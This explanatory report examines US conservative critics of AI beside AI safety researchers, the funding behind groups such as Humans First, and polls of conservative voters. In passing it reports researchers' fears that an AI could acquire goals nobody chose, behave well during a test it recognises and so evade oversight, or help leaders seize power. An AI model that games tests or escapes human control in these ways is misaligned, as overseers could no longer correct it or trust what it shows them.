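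Trump has been more willing to deal with China than his attacks on globalists suggest. In May 2026 he said that he and Xi Jinping had discussed possibly working together on AI guardrails. The America First Policy Institute praised this as a major step and suggested that it might help win him the Nobel Peace Prize. In July Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *US and China reportedly set to have AI talks in September* that the two governments planned to discuss the risks of their most powerful models. Guardrails are far less than the global ban Miller wants, but the institute's enthusiasm suggests that some nationalists will accept limits that an American president has negotiated.

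Another proposal would not require a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by CAIS founder Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, is the basis for CAIS's recommendations. It relies partly on deterrence. Each power would know that a reckless attempt to build superintelligence would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps with a cyberattack. No international body would have authority over Americans, but a government that misjudged what was happening inside a foreign data centre could start a war.

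## How do these arguments differ from those of AI safety researchers?

Geoffrey Miller's call for a global ban and CAIS's plan for deterrence both come from people who worried about superintelligence before most conservatives took an interest in it. Conservative critics have since borrowed much of the safety community's vocabulary, and members of both groups sign some of the same statements, but the two groups tend to describe different problems. The table gives each side's usual position, though every row has exceptions.

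| | Conservative critics | AI safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| **What causes the harm** | People with power, mainly technology executives and the officials who indulge them | A system that nobody can control |
| **What is lost** | Childhood, family, work, faith and self-government | Human control of the future, and perhaps every human life |
| **How they express certainty** | Moral judgement | Probability |
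| **When the harm comes** | Now | Within a few years or decades |
| **Whom they trust to speak** | Parents, clergy, workers and voters | Researchers, including some who have quit AI companies |
| **What they want** | Protection for children and jobs, a right to sue, local consent, tests of new models | Tests of new models, safety research, international limits or a halt |

### What causes the harm, and what is lost

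When Hawley warns about AI, he usually blames someone, such as an executive who replaces drivers or a company that offers chatbots to children. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Soares runs, make an argument that would apply to a patriotic owner as much as a greedy one. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that OpenAI and its rivals are trying to build AI that is smarter than humans at everything, and that life on Earth will end if they succeed, according to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* Engineers train a modern AI system until it performs well instead of writing its goals line by line, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it could end up with goals that nobody chose.

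The difference affects which remedies would work. Vance complained at Samford that AI's creators are secular progressives. Replacing them with Christian conservatives would address his complaint but not the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

Some safety researchers do worry about powerful people. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that a leader with loyal AI systems could seize a country, because he would no longer depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse his orders. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI companies themselves were among those who might take too much power. Bannon makes a similar charge against Silicon Valley in harsher language. Joe Allen is an exception among the populists, since he thinks well-meaning people can build something terrible.

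The losses that conservatives describe could happen even if AI never disobeyed anyone. A chatbot that does exactly what its maker intended can still come between a child and his parents. Safety researchers have usually concentrated on the loss of human control, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is closer to the conservative view. It argues that governments and markets serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI supplied those instead, institutions could gradually stop serving human interests, even if no machine rebelled. Hawley uses nearly the same reasoning when he warns that people who live on a government payment lose their independence.

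### Certainty and timing

Safety researchers often estimate the probability of the disasters they fear. The commentator Andrew Doyle cites an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, of a roughly 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction within thirty years. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 5 percent, while Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of catastrophe.

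Some reviewers who took the subject seriously were not persuaded by the book. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it "significantly less coherent" than the pair's earlier writing. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objected that its conclusion depends on open questions.

A safety researcher who thinks the risk is 10 percent can ask what would reduce it to 1 percent and whether the benefits would then be worth it, but a conservative who thinks superintelligence is a false god would object whatever the odds. Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk against past cases, so a figure like 20 percent looks more scientific than it is. A moral objection to building superintelligence at all has a different drawback, because even excellent evidence that the machine was safe would not answer it.

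Conservatives have a stronger case on timing, because the children discussed in Hawley's hearings have already died and some young people are already struggling to find junior office jobs. Safety researchers mainly fear systems that do not exist yet, though some expect them very soon. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, depicted superintelligence arriving within three years. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 narrowed the gap between the two groups, because Hawley could treat it as a crime that had already happened and safety researchers could treat it as an early sign of something much worse.

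### Trust and remedies

Doyle's examples show that the safety community tends to believe people who have left AI companies. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023. Jan Leike led OpenAI's work on alignment, which means making AI do what people intend. He left in 2024 and complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Mrinank Sharma, who ran a safeguards team at Anthropic, left in February 2026, saying that the world was in peril and that he would study poetry.

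People who give up a good job to issue a warning are probably sincere, though a populist might object that Jan Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, within weeks of leaving OpenAI. Senator Josh Hawley's subcommittee relied much more on parents than on former AI company employees. A mother knows what a chatbot wrote to her son, which a researcher may never see, but she can't predict any better than anyone else what a model will be able to do in 2030.

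Conservative critics of AI disagree among themselves about remedies, and so do safety researchers. Hawley wants a national moratorium on data centres, but Amy Kremer's group opposes one. Many safety researchers work at AI companies and want to keep building with better precautions. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that would put large collections of AI chips under international monitoring, and they want governments to destroy a rogue data centre if nothing else stops it.

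A deeper disagreement concerns humanity's long-term future. Yudkowsky has long hoped that humanity will go far beyond its limits, and he supports enhancing human intelligence so that smarter people can work out how to build AI safely. Rachel Bovard would call that transhumanism. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a hostile left-wing article, makes a similar accusation. It distinguishes the end of our species from an end that leaves no "posthuman" descendants, and calls the distinction crucial for understanding Yudkowsky and Soares. The word "eugenics" is unfair to people who are trying to prevent everyone's death. But national conservatives who join them would be allying with many people who want to delay superintelligence until it is safe, rather than renounce it.

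### Miller's talk

Miller is a useful case for comparing the two groups because he belongs to both. He calls himself a conservative and a patriot, and he has taught college courses on effective altruism. His NatCon talk was called "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything". A week later, he published the text as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025) on LessWrong, a forum where much of the safety community's thinking began.

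He told the audience that superintelligence would destroy five things they valued: human survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He began with survival, saying that today's systems are too complicated for anyone to read because reciting all of a model's connection weights aloud would take about 130,000 years. He compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, with experts disagreeing only about whether the revolver holds one round or five. With six chambers, that is a 17 to 83 percent chance of death.

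He said that when he talks about extinction, many people seem "weirdly unconcerned" because they find it too speculative or too distant. He therefore spent most of the talk on what would happen if everyone survived and the AI industry got its best case.

On education, he cited his own classroom, where he had returned to pencil-and-paper tests because students were using AI to cheat. He predicted that superintelligent tutors would eventually teach children the values of "Bay Area" progressives. On work, he argued that AI would learn any new job faster than a person could retrain, so everyone would depend on welfare. He put the cost at $20 trillion a year, roughly two-thirds of what the American economy produces, and doubted that AI companies would keep paying the taxes to fund it. He said young people who got used to an AI partner would find no human good enough to marry. He also said AI developers,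 most of whom he described as liberal atheists, were summoning a "sand-god" (computer chips are made of silicon, which comes from sand).

He ended by calling for an immediate global halt, with treaties to enforce it. He also wanted people to treat developers as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith".

### Which of his claims do safety researchers share?

Most safety researchers would accept much of the opening, including that extinction is possible and that nobody fully understands how large models work. Many also agree that a machine able to do every job could leave people without bargaining power. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called this "the intelligence curse" in a 2025 series of essays, comparing it to what happens in countries whose rulers live off oil and neglect their people. Miller shares this worry when he doubts that companies would fund everyone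 forever.

AI safety researchers would dispute several of Miller's factual claims. He said that almost everyone in AI sees superintelligence as Russian roulette, which is hard to reconcile with a median estimate of 5 percent among researchers. He also said that every head of a major AI company had warned of serious extinction risks. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement on extinction, and Musk has often warned about it, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not sign. Miller's claim that we have "no idea" how language models work is an overstatement. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2025, for instance, that a model writing a rhyming couplet had chosen the rhyme before it began the second line.

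The dispute over marriage and work is partly about values. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, discusses AI companions as a possible threat to people's autonomy, but it finds the evidence mixed and does not predict the end of marriage. Many in the safety community would welcome a world in which machines did all the work, provided that people controlled the machines and shared the proceeds, whereas Miller regards that world as a disaster.

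Some claims make sense only to an audience of national conservatives. A safety researcher has no professional reason to care whether an AI tutor is Christian, whether AI systems would "assimilate", or whether AI developers are apostates. "Apostate" means someone who has abandoned a faith, so it is an odd charge against people who Miller says are mostly atheists. The label "traitor" also fits badly with his demand for a global ban, because it implies that a Chinese developer would be a patriot.

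Miller already wanted to shame AI developers before NatCon, although the insults he used there were new. In 2023, he argued for a moral backlash against AI on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

He also told Shyam Sankar at the conference that the industry sees humanity as a "bootloader" for superintelligence, the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. A post by Elon Musk thirteen months later, in October 2026, gave this claim some support. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes Musk as writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Many readers thought he was endorsing humanity's replacement, and Miller responded that the mask had been torn off. Musk had used the same image in 2014 to express a fear. His later post is alarming if he meant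 it, but it shows the views of only one owner, the one Vance exempted from criticism.

### The dispute online

LessWrong readers were less enthusiastic about the talk than the NatCon audience was. Kaj Sotala, a regular writer on the site, had expected to like a presentation of AI safety in language conservatives appreciate. He complained that the talk instead spent much of its time "demonizing anyone associated with building AI", including much of the safety community.

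Miller included Rationalists, the community around LessWrong, among the groups he said treat superintelligence as a god. Sotala thought conservatives who believed this would dismiss the people who had done the most work on the problem. Another reader pointed out that many Rationalists, including Yudkowsky, oppose building superintelligence. Miller replied that he had only described an overlap between the groups, and that many Rationalists had gone to work for AI companies.

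Posting as geoffreymiller, he also defended the harsh language. He wrote that regulation and treaties would not be enough, and that moral stigma was "the main lever of social power that we have". He saw "zero prospect" that technical safety work would slow reckless development, and thought companies often used such work to look responsible.

Sotala then asked why Miller, who said that AI should not become a partisan issue, had described it in such partisan terms. He suggested that if conservatives hear that AI will impose left-wing values, some liberals may decide it sounds like a good idea. In the comments on *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, Miller answered that different audiences need different arguments. He would talk to conservatives about the dignity of work and the sanctity of marriage, and to liberals about the gap between AI trillionaires and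 everyone else.

This is ordinary persuasion as long as each argument is true. Sotala accepted the strategy but disputed the claim that the big AI companies wanted people's most important relationships to be with chatbots, since several of them trained their models to refuse sexual role-play. When another reader mentioned Zuckerberg's plans for AI friends, Sotala conceded that Miller's description roughly fitted Meta as well as Musk's company. Another commenter objected to the stigma, arguing that the first priority should be an accurate understanding of the risks and that "not everyone associated with AI deserves to be morally stigmatized".

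On the EA Forum, a commenter disputed Miller's claim that people who know more about AI generally put the chance of doom higher, pointing out that large numbers of well-informed engineers were happily building AI. Miller revised the claim to cover people who know more about AI risk and safety, and said that developers had strong incentives to avoid the subject. The commenter still saw a problem of reverse causation, because people who are already worried are more likely to study the risks. This is a good objection to every survey of safety researchers. Miller's point about incentives is also fair, but it gives a reason to discount the optimists without showing that the pessimists are right.

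In an earlier LessWrong discussion, *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*, commenters debated whether such an alliance could last. One of them, dr_s, thought much of the hostility came from chatbots disagreeing with conservatives, which a company could fix by making its chatbot agree with them. He also predicted that many of these allies would disappear if Trump clearly supported AI, and said he would trust the Catholic Church more. Miller asked him how many Trump supporters he had talked to about AI. Others argued that allies don't have to be friends, and compared this to America's alliance with the Soviet Union against Hitler.

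The following year's events only partly supported dr_s's view. Hawley and three other Republicans fell silent when Trump signed his order against state AI laws in December 2025. But the day after Trump called the danger a hoax in September 2026, Bannon appeared with Bernie Sanders, and Hawley kept pressing for his bills. The existence of Grok, Musk's more right-leaning chatbot, didn't satisfy either man.

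### Joe Allen's doubts

Joe Allen has talked with many of the same researchers as Miller, and interviewed Soares around the time of NatCon, but he has not adopted their forecast. In Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, he says he was never convinced that AI would lead to collective ruin. He found some overlap between his concerns and those of the people who expect it, whom he calls "doomers", and thought their warnings were compelling enough to start a social movement, even if exaggerated.

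Allen mainly objects to transhumanism. If people merged with machines, he would think the worst had happened even if everyone survived and was happy about it, whereas a researcher who had worried only about extinction could stop worrying.

He does expect advanced AI to outdo humans at deception and strategy. That view is close to the doomers' conclusion, and his reasons for not accepting their conclusion are less clear than his dislike of transhumanism. He may doubt that engineers will build what they promise.

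It is also uncomfortable to build a movement on warnings one considers exaggerated. Allen told Transformer that people now need waking up less to AI than to "false narratives, exaggerated narratives, manipulative narratives". If voters later decide the extinction warnings were overblown, they may stop listening to his other complaints too. The LessWrong commenter who wanted to put accuracy first made much the same point to Miller.

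Allen helped plan Humans First as a movement for both left and right, but quit when it became a conservative group. He told Transformer that nonpartisanship might be a "pipe dream", though he suggested he was willing to pursue it anyway. Many in the AI safety community share his wish to keep the debate over AI's dangers out of party politics.

### The October 2025 statement

The two groups came closest to a common position on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports it. It has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures.

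Bannon and Glenn Beck, the radio host who founded Blaze Media, signed the open letter. So did Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. According to the Future of Life Institute, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

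One reason for this breadth is that the statement's short introduction mentions almost every fear in the debate, including economic obsolescence, loss of freedom and dignity, threats to national security, and extinction. People who worry only about wages can therefore sign it alongside people who expect everyone to die. The two conditions, that scientists judge superintelligence safe and that the public wants it, also appeal to different people. Populists have demanded public consent for years, but the requirement for scientific agreement gives a veto to experts whom many of them distrust.

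Hardin (2026) collected some of the signatories' reasons for signing in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, written for the institute. Bengio wrote about what scientists must do to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating such machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral" and completely unnecessary. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was just a demand for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

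If researchers found a reliable way to control superintelligence and voters approved of building it, Bengio and Russell would have what they asked for, but Moore would presumably still think it immoral to build.

The Star's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) describes Bannon and Beck's support for the ban as a possible sign of growing unease on the populist right. Bannon's speech at NatCon the month before suggests that he cared at least as much about who makes the decisions as about what the machines might do.

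### Where they agree

Conservative critics of AI and safety researchers agree in substance when they would support the same law, and testing is the best example. In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill under which the Energy Department would test advanced models for dangers that include a loss of human control. Bannon and Kremer asked Trump to vet models before release. Safety researchers have spent years designing tests of this kind, and Hawley can use them without sharing the researchers' estimate of the risk of extinction.

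Yudkowsky and Soares would find pre-release testing inadequate, because a dangerous system already exists before its release and could behave well during a test if it recognised the test. Most conservative critics and the moderate part of the safety community support such testing, but the most pessimistic researchers ask for something much stronger.

Both sides also want AI companies to pay for the damage they cause. Hawley and Richard Durbin have proposed letting people sue AI developers as makers of defective products, and Hawley has promised a bill on attacks by AI agents. The safety community's main fear is extinction, after which nobody could sue. To address this, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages when a company causes a smaller harm that could easily have become a catastrophe. The damages would reflect the risk the company took, giving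 it a reason to be careful before the worst happened. A populist could support this proposal simply because it makes Silicon Valley companies pay.

In other cases the two sides use the same words to mean different things. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is about keeping humans in charge of AI, is endorsed by the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders, as well as Pause AI and the Future of Life Institute. Almost nobody opposes keeping humans in charge, but the phrase doesn't specify which humans. When safety researchers speak of control, they usually mean that an AI system does what its operators intend, while Hawley means that citizens govern the operators. An AI that perfectly obeyed one billionaire would be under control in the first sense, but it is close to what Hawley fears most.

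## Did the AI safety movement create the conservative campaigns?

AI safety groups started or paid for several of the campaigns that now warn conservatives about AI, but conservatives had been making most of the arguments for years. Many on the tech right go further and call the campaigns astroturf, meaning that an undisclosed interest organises or pays for an apparently popular movement. Their main example is Humans First, which organised the data-centre protests of July 2026.

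### How Humans First began

Joe Allen was summing up his views on AI as "Humans First" by May 2025. He says he began discussing a new group that summer with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). In January 2026, Zhang and a CAIS colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California. People at CAIS also asked around for someone to lead the group's conservative half. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who runs a separate AI safety group, recommended Amy Kremer, who had met Allen in December.

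Most of these details come from Transformer, an AI news site with an interest in the dispute. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which grew out of effective altruism and has also funded CAIS. Coefficient's main backer is Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Transformer disclosed its funding in the article and included details that help the critics, such as CAIS's search for a conservative leader. Other outlets have confirmed the central facts.

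Humans First launched publicly in March as a nonpartisan group. Kremer led its right wing, and Alexander McCoy, who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris, led its left. About 75 people came to a meeting that month in a Manhattan church, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organisers, told NBC that CAIS had incubated the group and given it a start-up loan, which it would repay from donations.

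Humans First's main campaign at the time asked politicians to pledge to refuse money from AI companies. Spitfire News, whose reporter attended the meeting, found that the pledge covered 11 firms, including Anthropic, which weakens the claim that the group is a front for Anthropic. The reporter also found that the speakers and the crowd leaned left.

Humans First kept both its left and right wings for about another month. In April it announced that it was now a group of "grassroots conservatives", with Kremer as chair. She told the Washington Examiner that the left and the right "operate in completely different ways", and told Transformer that her followers would not trust a movement with official ties to the other side. In Transformer's view, attacks from the tech right, which accused the group of being secretly left-wing, also played a significant part in the change.

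Allen, who wanted no ties to either party, left because of the split. McCoy has also left, after helping to set up the left wing as a separate organisation. Kremer hired veterans of Trump's campaigns, as well as Cathy Latham, who in 2020 signed a certificate falsely stating that Trump had won Georgia.

### The charge of astroturfing

David Sacks was attacking the safety movement's funding before Humans First existed. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for turning Americans against AI. His evidence was a survey in which 83 percent of people in China and only 39 percent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But the polling firm Ipsos had found nearly the same gap, 78 percent to 35 percent, about a year before ChatGPT came out, so propaganda about chatbots cannot explain it.

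The conservative writer Jordan Schachtel made the case against Humans First in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. Sacks shared the essay during the church meeting, and his post drew more than 21 million views. Schachtel's account of the group's origins is largely accurate. He identified Zhang and Agarwal as its founders and complained that its website did not mention them. Fox News later reviewed the incorporation records and found that they listed CAIS staff as the first employees, according to Curtis's (2026) *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*.

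Open Philanthropy gave CAIS more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, and CAIS lent Humans First an undisclosed sum in 2026. Nobody has shown that the loan came from those grants, or that Moskovitz knew about it.

Schachtel also infers a motive, calling Humans First a "censorship vehicle" that would let progressives decide what chatbots may say, but he quotes no proposal from the group to do this. CAIS denied that effective altruists had used it to plant conservative activists, and said that the less influence effective altruists had on AI safety, the better. Allen told NBC, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged." His record supports him, since he had warned "War Room" listeners about transhumanism for four years before the talks with CAIS.

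The Bull Moose Project, a populist advocacy group, published a much broader accusation in late April. *The $43 Billion Machine* describes a network of effective altruists and people connected to Anthropic that has spent $5.9 billion and promised $37.8 billion more. It says that 99.8 percent of the network's political donations went to Democrats. These figures are a poor measure of spending on AI campaigns. Donors have only pledged most of the $43 billion, and one of the funders, Coefficient Giving, has spent heavily on causes such as preventing malaria. Another funder, Reid Hoffman, invests in AI companies and argues against slowing them down.

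The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports a more relevant allegation from Bull Moose, which says the movement hired half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover". CAIS's search for someone like Kremer partly fits that description. But hiring Republicans to reach Republicans is ordinary politics, and it becomes deceptive only when the public cannot find out who is paying.

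Other critics look at who joined the protests. Curtis points out that a chapter of the Illinois Green Party organised one of the July events. Berrien, in *Fake MAGA?*, notes that Humans First used Action Network, an online organising service for progressive causes. He also claims that the group retreated from "America First" to calling itself nonpartisan, but he has the order backwards. The group was nonpartisan in March and became an "America First" group in April.

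By September the Trump administration itself was blaming effective altruism for spreading fear of AI. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that critics saw this as a way to distract from the public's own growing concern.

### Kremer's answers

Kremer told Transformer that she had not known what effective altruism was until a couple of months earlier. She told the Examiner, "We have not taken any money from [Moskovitz]. I don't know who he is." She added that he had not given to CAIS for several years and that Humans First had separated from CAIS before she joined.

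Kremer's denial about Moskovitz may be literally true, but it does not settle the matter. The known grants to CAIS continued until about two years before Humans First began. Humans First may have been legally separate from CAIS when Kremer arrived, but people at CAIS had asked for the recommendation that brought her in. She told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid the loan, and she would not say how large it was. The group did not answer Transformer's question about other funders. It could weaken the astroturf charge considerably by publishing the size of the loan and the names of any other funders.

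Kremer is more convincing about her independence. "I am not for sale," she said, and she has lost friends in the party over her positions. Talcott (2026) reported in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers* that Kremer, who sits on the Republican National Committee, led a bus tour against data centres in September through states with close midterm races. She says that stories about chatbots manipulating children drew her to the subject.

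Kremer also accused her critics of taking AI money, and some of them work for groups with ties to the industry. By August, Schachtel was a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a pro-AI group that Sacks had endorsed. Nathan Leamer, who compared Kremer to a leader of the storming of the Bastille, runs Build American AI. It is the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a political spending committee, or super PAC, whose donors include Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

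Logan Dobson claimed, apparently wrongly, that photographs of Humans First protesters were AI-generated. He works for Targeted Victory, a Republican consultancy whose co-founder helps run Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. When Transformer asked Leamer who funded his own groups, he attacked Transformer's funding and provided no list of donors, according to its article *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*.

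The Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, a pro-Trump organisation, according to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. But its report has no documented AI funding, and in 2023 and 2024 the group asked candidates to refuse donations from large technology companies.

### Paying to reach conservatives

Steinhauser's own group, the Alliance for Secure AI, began advertising in June 2025, before Allen's talks with CAIS had led to anything. It made one advertisement for Fox News and Newsmax and another for MSNBC and CNN. The conservative version showed Ted Cruz asking Elon Musk about the odds of killer robots annihilating humanity, and Musk answering, "Likely 20 percent." It then showed Bannon warning that technology companies' productivity gains would eliminate human workers. The liberal version used the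 New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein instead.

Steinhauser has run campaigns for Republicans including Senator John Cornyn, so he already understood conservative voters. His background does not show who paid for the advertisements. In November 2026 the Alliance joined other safety nonprofits in suing Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers to stop them from releasing new models, so it is unlikely to be acting on Anthropic's behalf.

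Public First Action has much closer ties to Anthropic. Two former congressmen, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, founded it as a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. In July 2026 it announced a $15 million project to support Republicans who favoured safeguards. The first advertisements cost more than $7 million and featured Hawley, Senators Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, and Representative Byron Donalds, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*.

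Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million four days after the project's announcement. Anthropic (2026) said that neither donation could go towards influencing a candidate's election. The restriction has limited practical effect, because a group that receives $40 million for public education can spend more of its other money on elections. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to an affiliated super PAC, without that restriction.

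Most of the other donors are unknown. Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so about three-quarters came from elsewhere, and we can't tell whose money paid for the conservative project. Republicans who saw Hawley in one of the advertisements would probably be surprised that the sponsor's largest known donor was an AI company.

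Sacks's charge of regulatory capture could apply to these donations, but Anthropic is also asking for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, including Anthropic's own. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic's money with that of OpenAI's executives and Andreessen's firm in a total of more than $180 million for the 2026 elections. Counting the money together is sensible because part of this fight is between AI companies.

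Opponents of regulation on the AI companies' side court the same voters with similar methods. Build American AI claims a grassroots following, but it spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements to collect at least 500,000 names, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. The advertisements asked people to help America "beat China". A marketing agency also offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to spread the group's warnings about China. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that safety groups have backed influencers' videos too.

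Innovation Council Action aims at Trump's supporters more directly. It said in March that it would spend $100 million, though Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found that it had started slowly. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* reports that the group's leader, Taylor Budowich, took part in the effort to undermine the 2020 election result. Leamer's complaint about Kremer's past therefore also applies to his own side.

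### What came first?

One way to test the astroturf charge is to look at what existed before safety groups began spending money to reach conservatives. The earliest clear date for that spending is June 2025, when the Alliance for Secure AI went on Fox News.

| Date | What happened | Known role of the safety movement |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | Allen covers transhumanism for "War Room" and publishes *Dark Aeon* | None |
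| September 2023 | Hawley and Blumenthal propose licences for advanced AI and a right to sue | Amodei and the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had testified to their subcommittee |
| May 2024 – March 2025 | Local opposition blocks or delays $64 billion of data-centre projects, by the research group Data Center Watch's count | None |
| January 2025 | Conservatives publish their statement on technology and the family | None |
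| June 2025 | Republicans fight the ban on state AI laws | The Alliance for Secure AI starts advertising |
| October 2025 | Bannon and Glenn Beck sign the statement against superintelligence | The Future of Life Institute organised it |
| January 2026 | Humans First incorporates | CAIS staff founded it and CAIS lent it money |
| July 2026 | Public First Action starts its conservative project | Anthropic is its largest known donor |

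The arguments about children, transhumanism and work came first. Schachtel largely concedes this for Bannon and Beck, writing that the coalition's architects "didn't build these views" but "harvested them".

The movement's role in the fight over state laws is harder to judge because the Alliance was campaigning at the time, but many Republicans had obvious reasons of their own to oppose the federal ban. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that her legislature had just passed a law protecting children from AI. The ban would have undone it, and the legislature would not meet again in regular session for two years.

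Local anger over data centres also came before Humans First. In Kenilworth, New Jersey, residents were already going to council meetings when the group invited local campaigns to join its national day of protest. Renee Spaziani, who helped organise the event there, learned only that day that Kremer had helped organise the January 6 rally. None of the protesters who spoke to Transformer seemed to know much about Humans First beyond its name. Open invitations would also explain the Green Party's involvement in Illinois without a hidden left-wing network. Humans First added a shared date and national publicity.

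The safety movement contributed most to the alliances between groups. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, personally invited people to the January 2026 meeting in New Orleans that produced the Pro-Human AI Declaration, according to The Verge. Unions and conservative Christians might have formed an alliance without him, but they had not done so before.

The critics' best example is the May 2026 letter asking Trump to vet AI models. Humans First organised it, and the signatories included Steinhauser and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. The letter asked for mandatory testing, which safety researchers had wanted for years. Bannon and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies also signed, and both had been criticising the industry before CAIS set up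 Humans First. Safety groups gave the two men a specific demand and a campaign to join, but both already had their own reasons to want AI companies controlled.

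## Do conservative voters share these fears, and which messages move them?

Safety groups and AI companies both spent heavily in 2026 to reach conservative voters, and both claimed those voters were already on their side. Polls partly support both claims. Most Republicans think AI is developing too fast and want the government to set limits on it, but they worry less than Democrats do, and few voters count AI among the country's biggest problems. In message tests, messages about jobs and children do best and messages about extinction do worst, though one test suggests that conservatives take the larger dangers more seriously when they hear about something that has already gone wrong.

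### Worried, but less than Democrats

Local Republican officials were already becoming more supportive of AI regulation in 2023. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and 504 in spring 2023. The share of Republican officials who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 43 to 68 percent, while the share of Democrats rose from 75 to 84 percent. Officials in the two parties expected similar effects from AI and disagreed more about policy. Local officials follow politics more closely than most voters, so these figures are a better guide to local Republican leaders than to Republican voters.

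Among the public, Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned about AI in 2025. In a Pew Research Center poll of 5,023 adults that June, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

By 2026 most polls showed a gap. In early May YouGov asked, for The Economist, whether AI was developing too fast (YouGov, 2026), and it asked a similar question three weeks later (YouGov, 2026). In September it asked how serious the risks were (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). Late that month the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). YouGov has also tracked worry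 about AI causing human extinction since 2023 (*Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*).

| Poll | Date | Opinion | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 9–11 May 2026 | AI is moving too fast | 68% of Republicans | 77% of Democrats |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 66% of Republicans | 71% of Democrats |
| YouGov | 18–21 September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 29% of Republicans | 53% of Democrats |
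| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 54% of Republicans | 76% of Democrats |
| YouGov | 2023 | Concerned that AI could end humanity | 45% of conservatives | 42% of liberals |
| YouGov | September 2026 | Concerned that AI could end humanity | 44% of conservatives | 61% of liberals |

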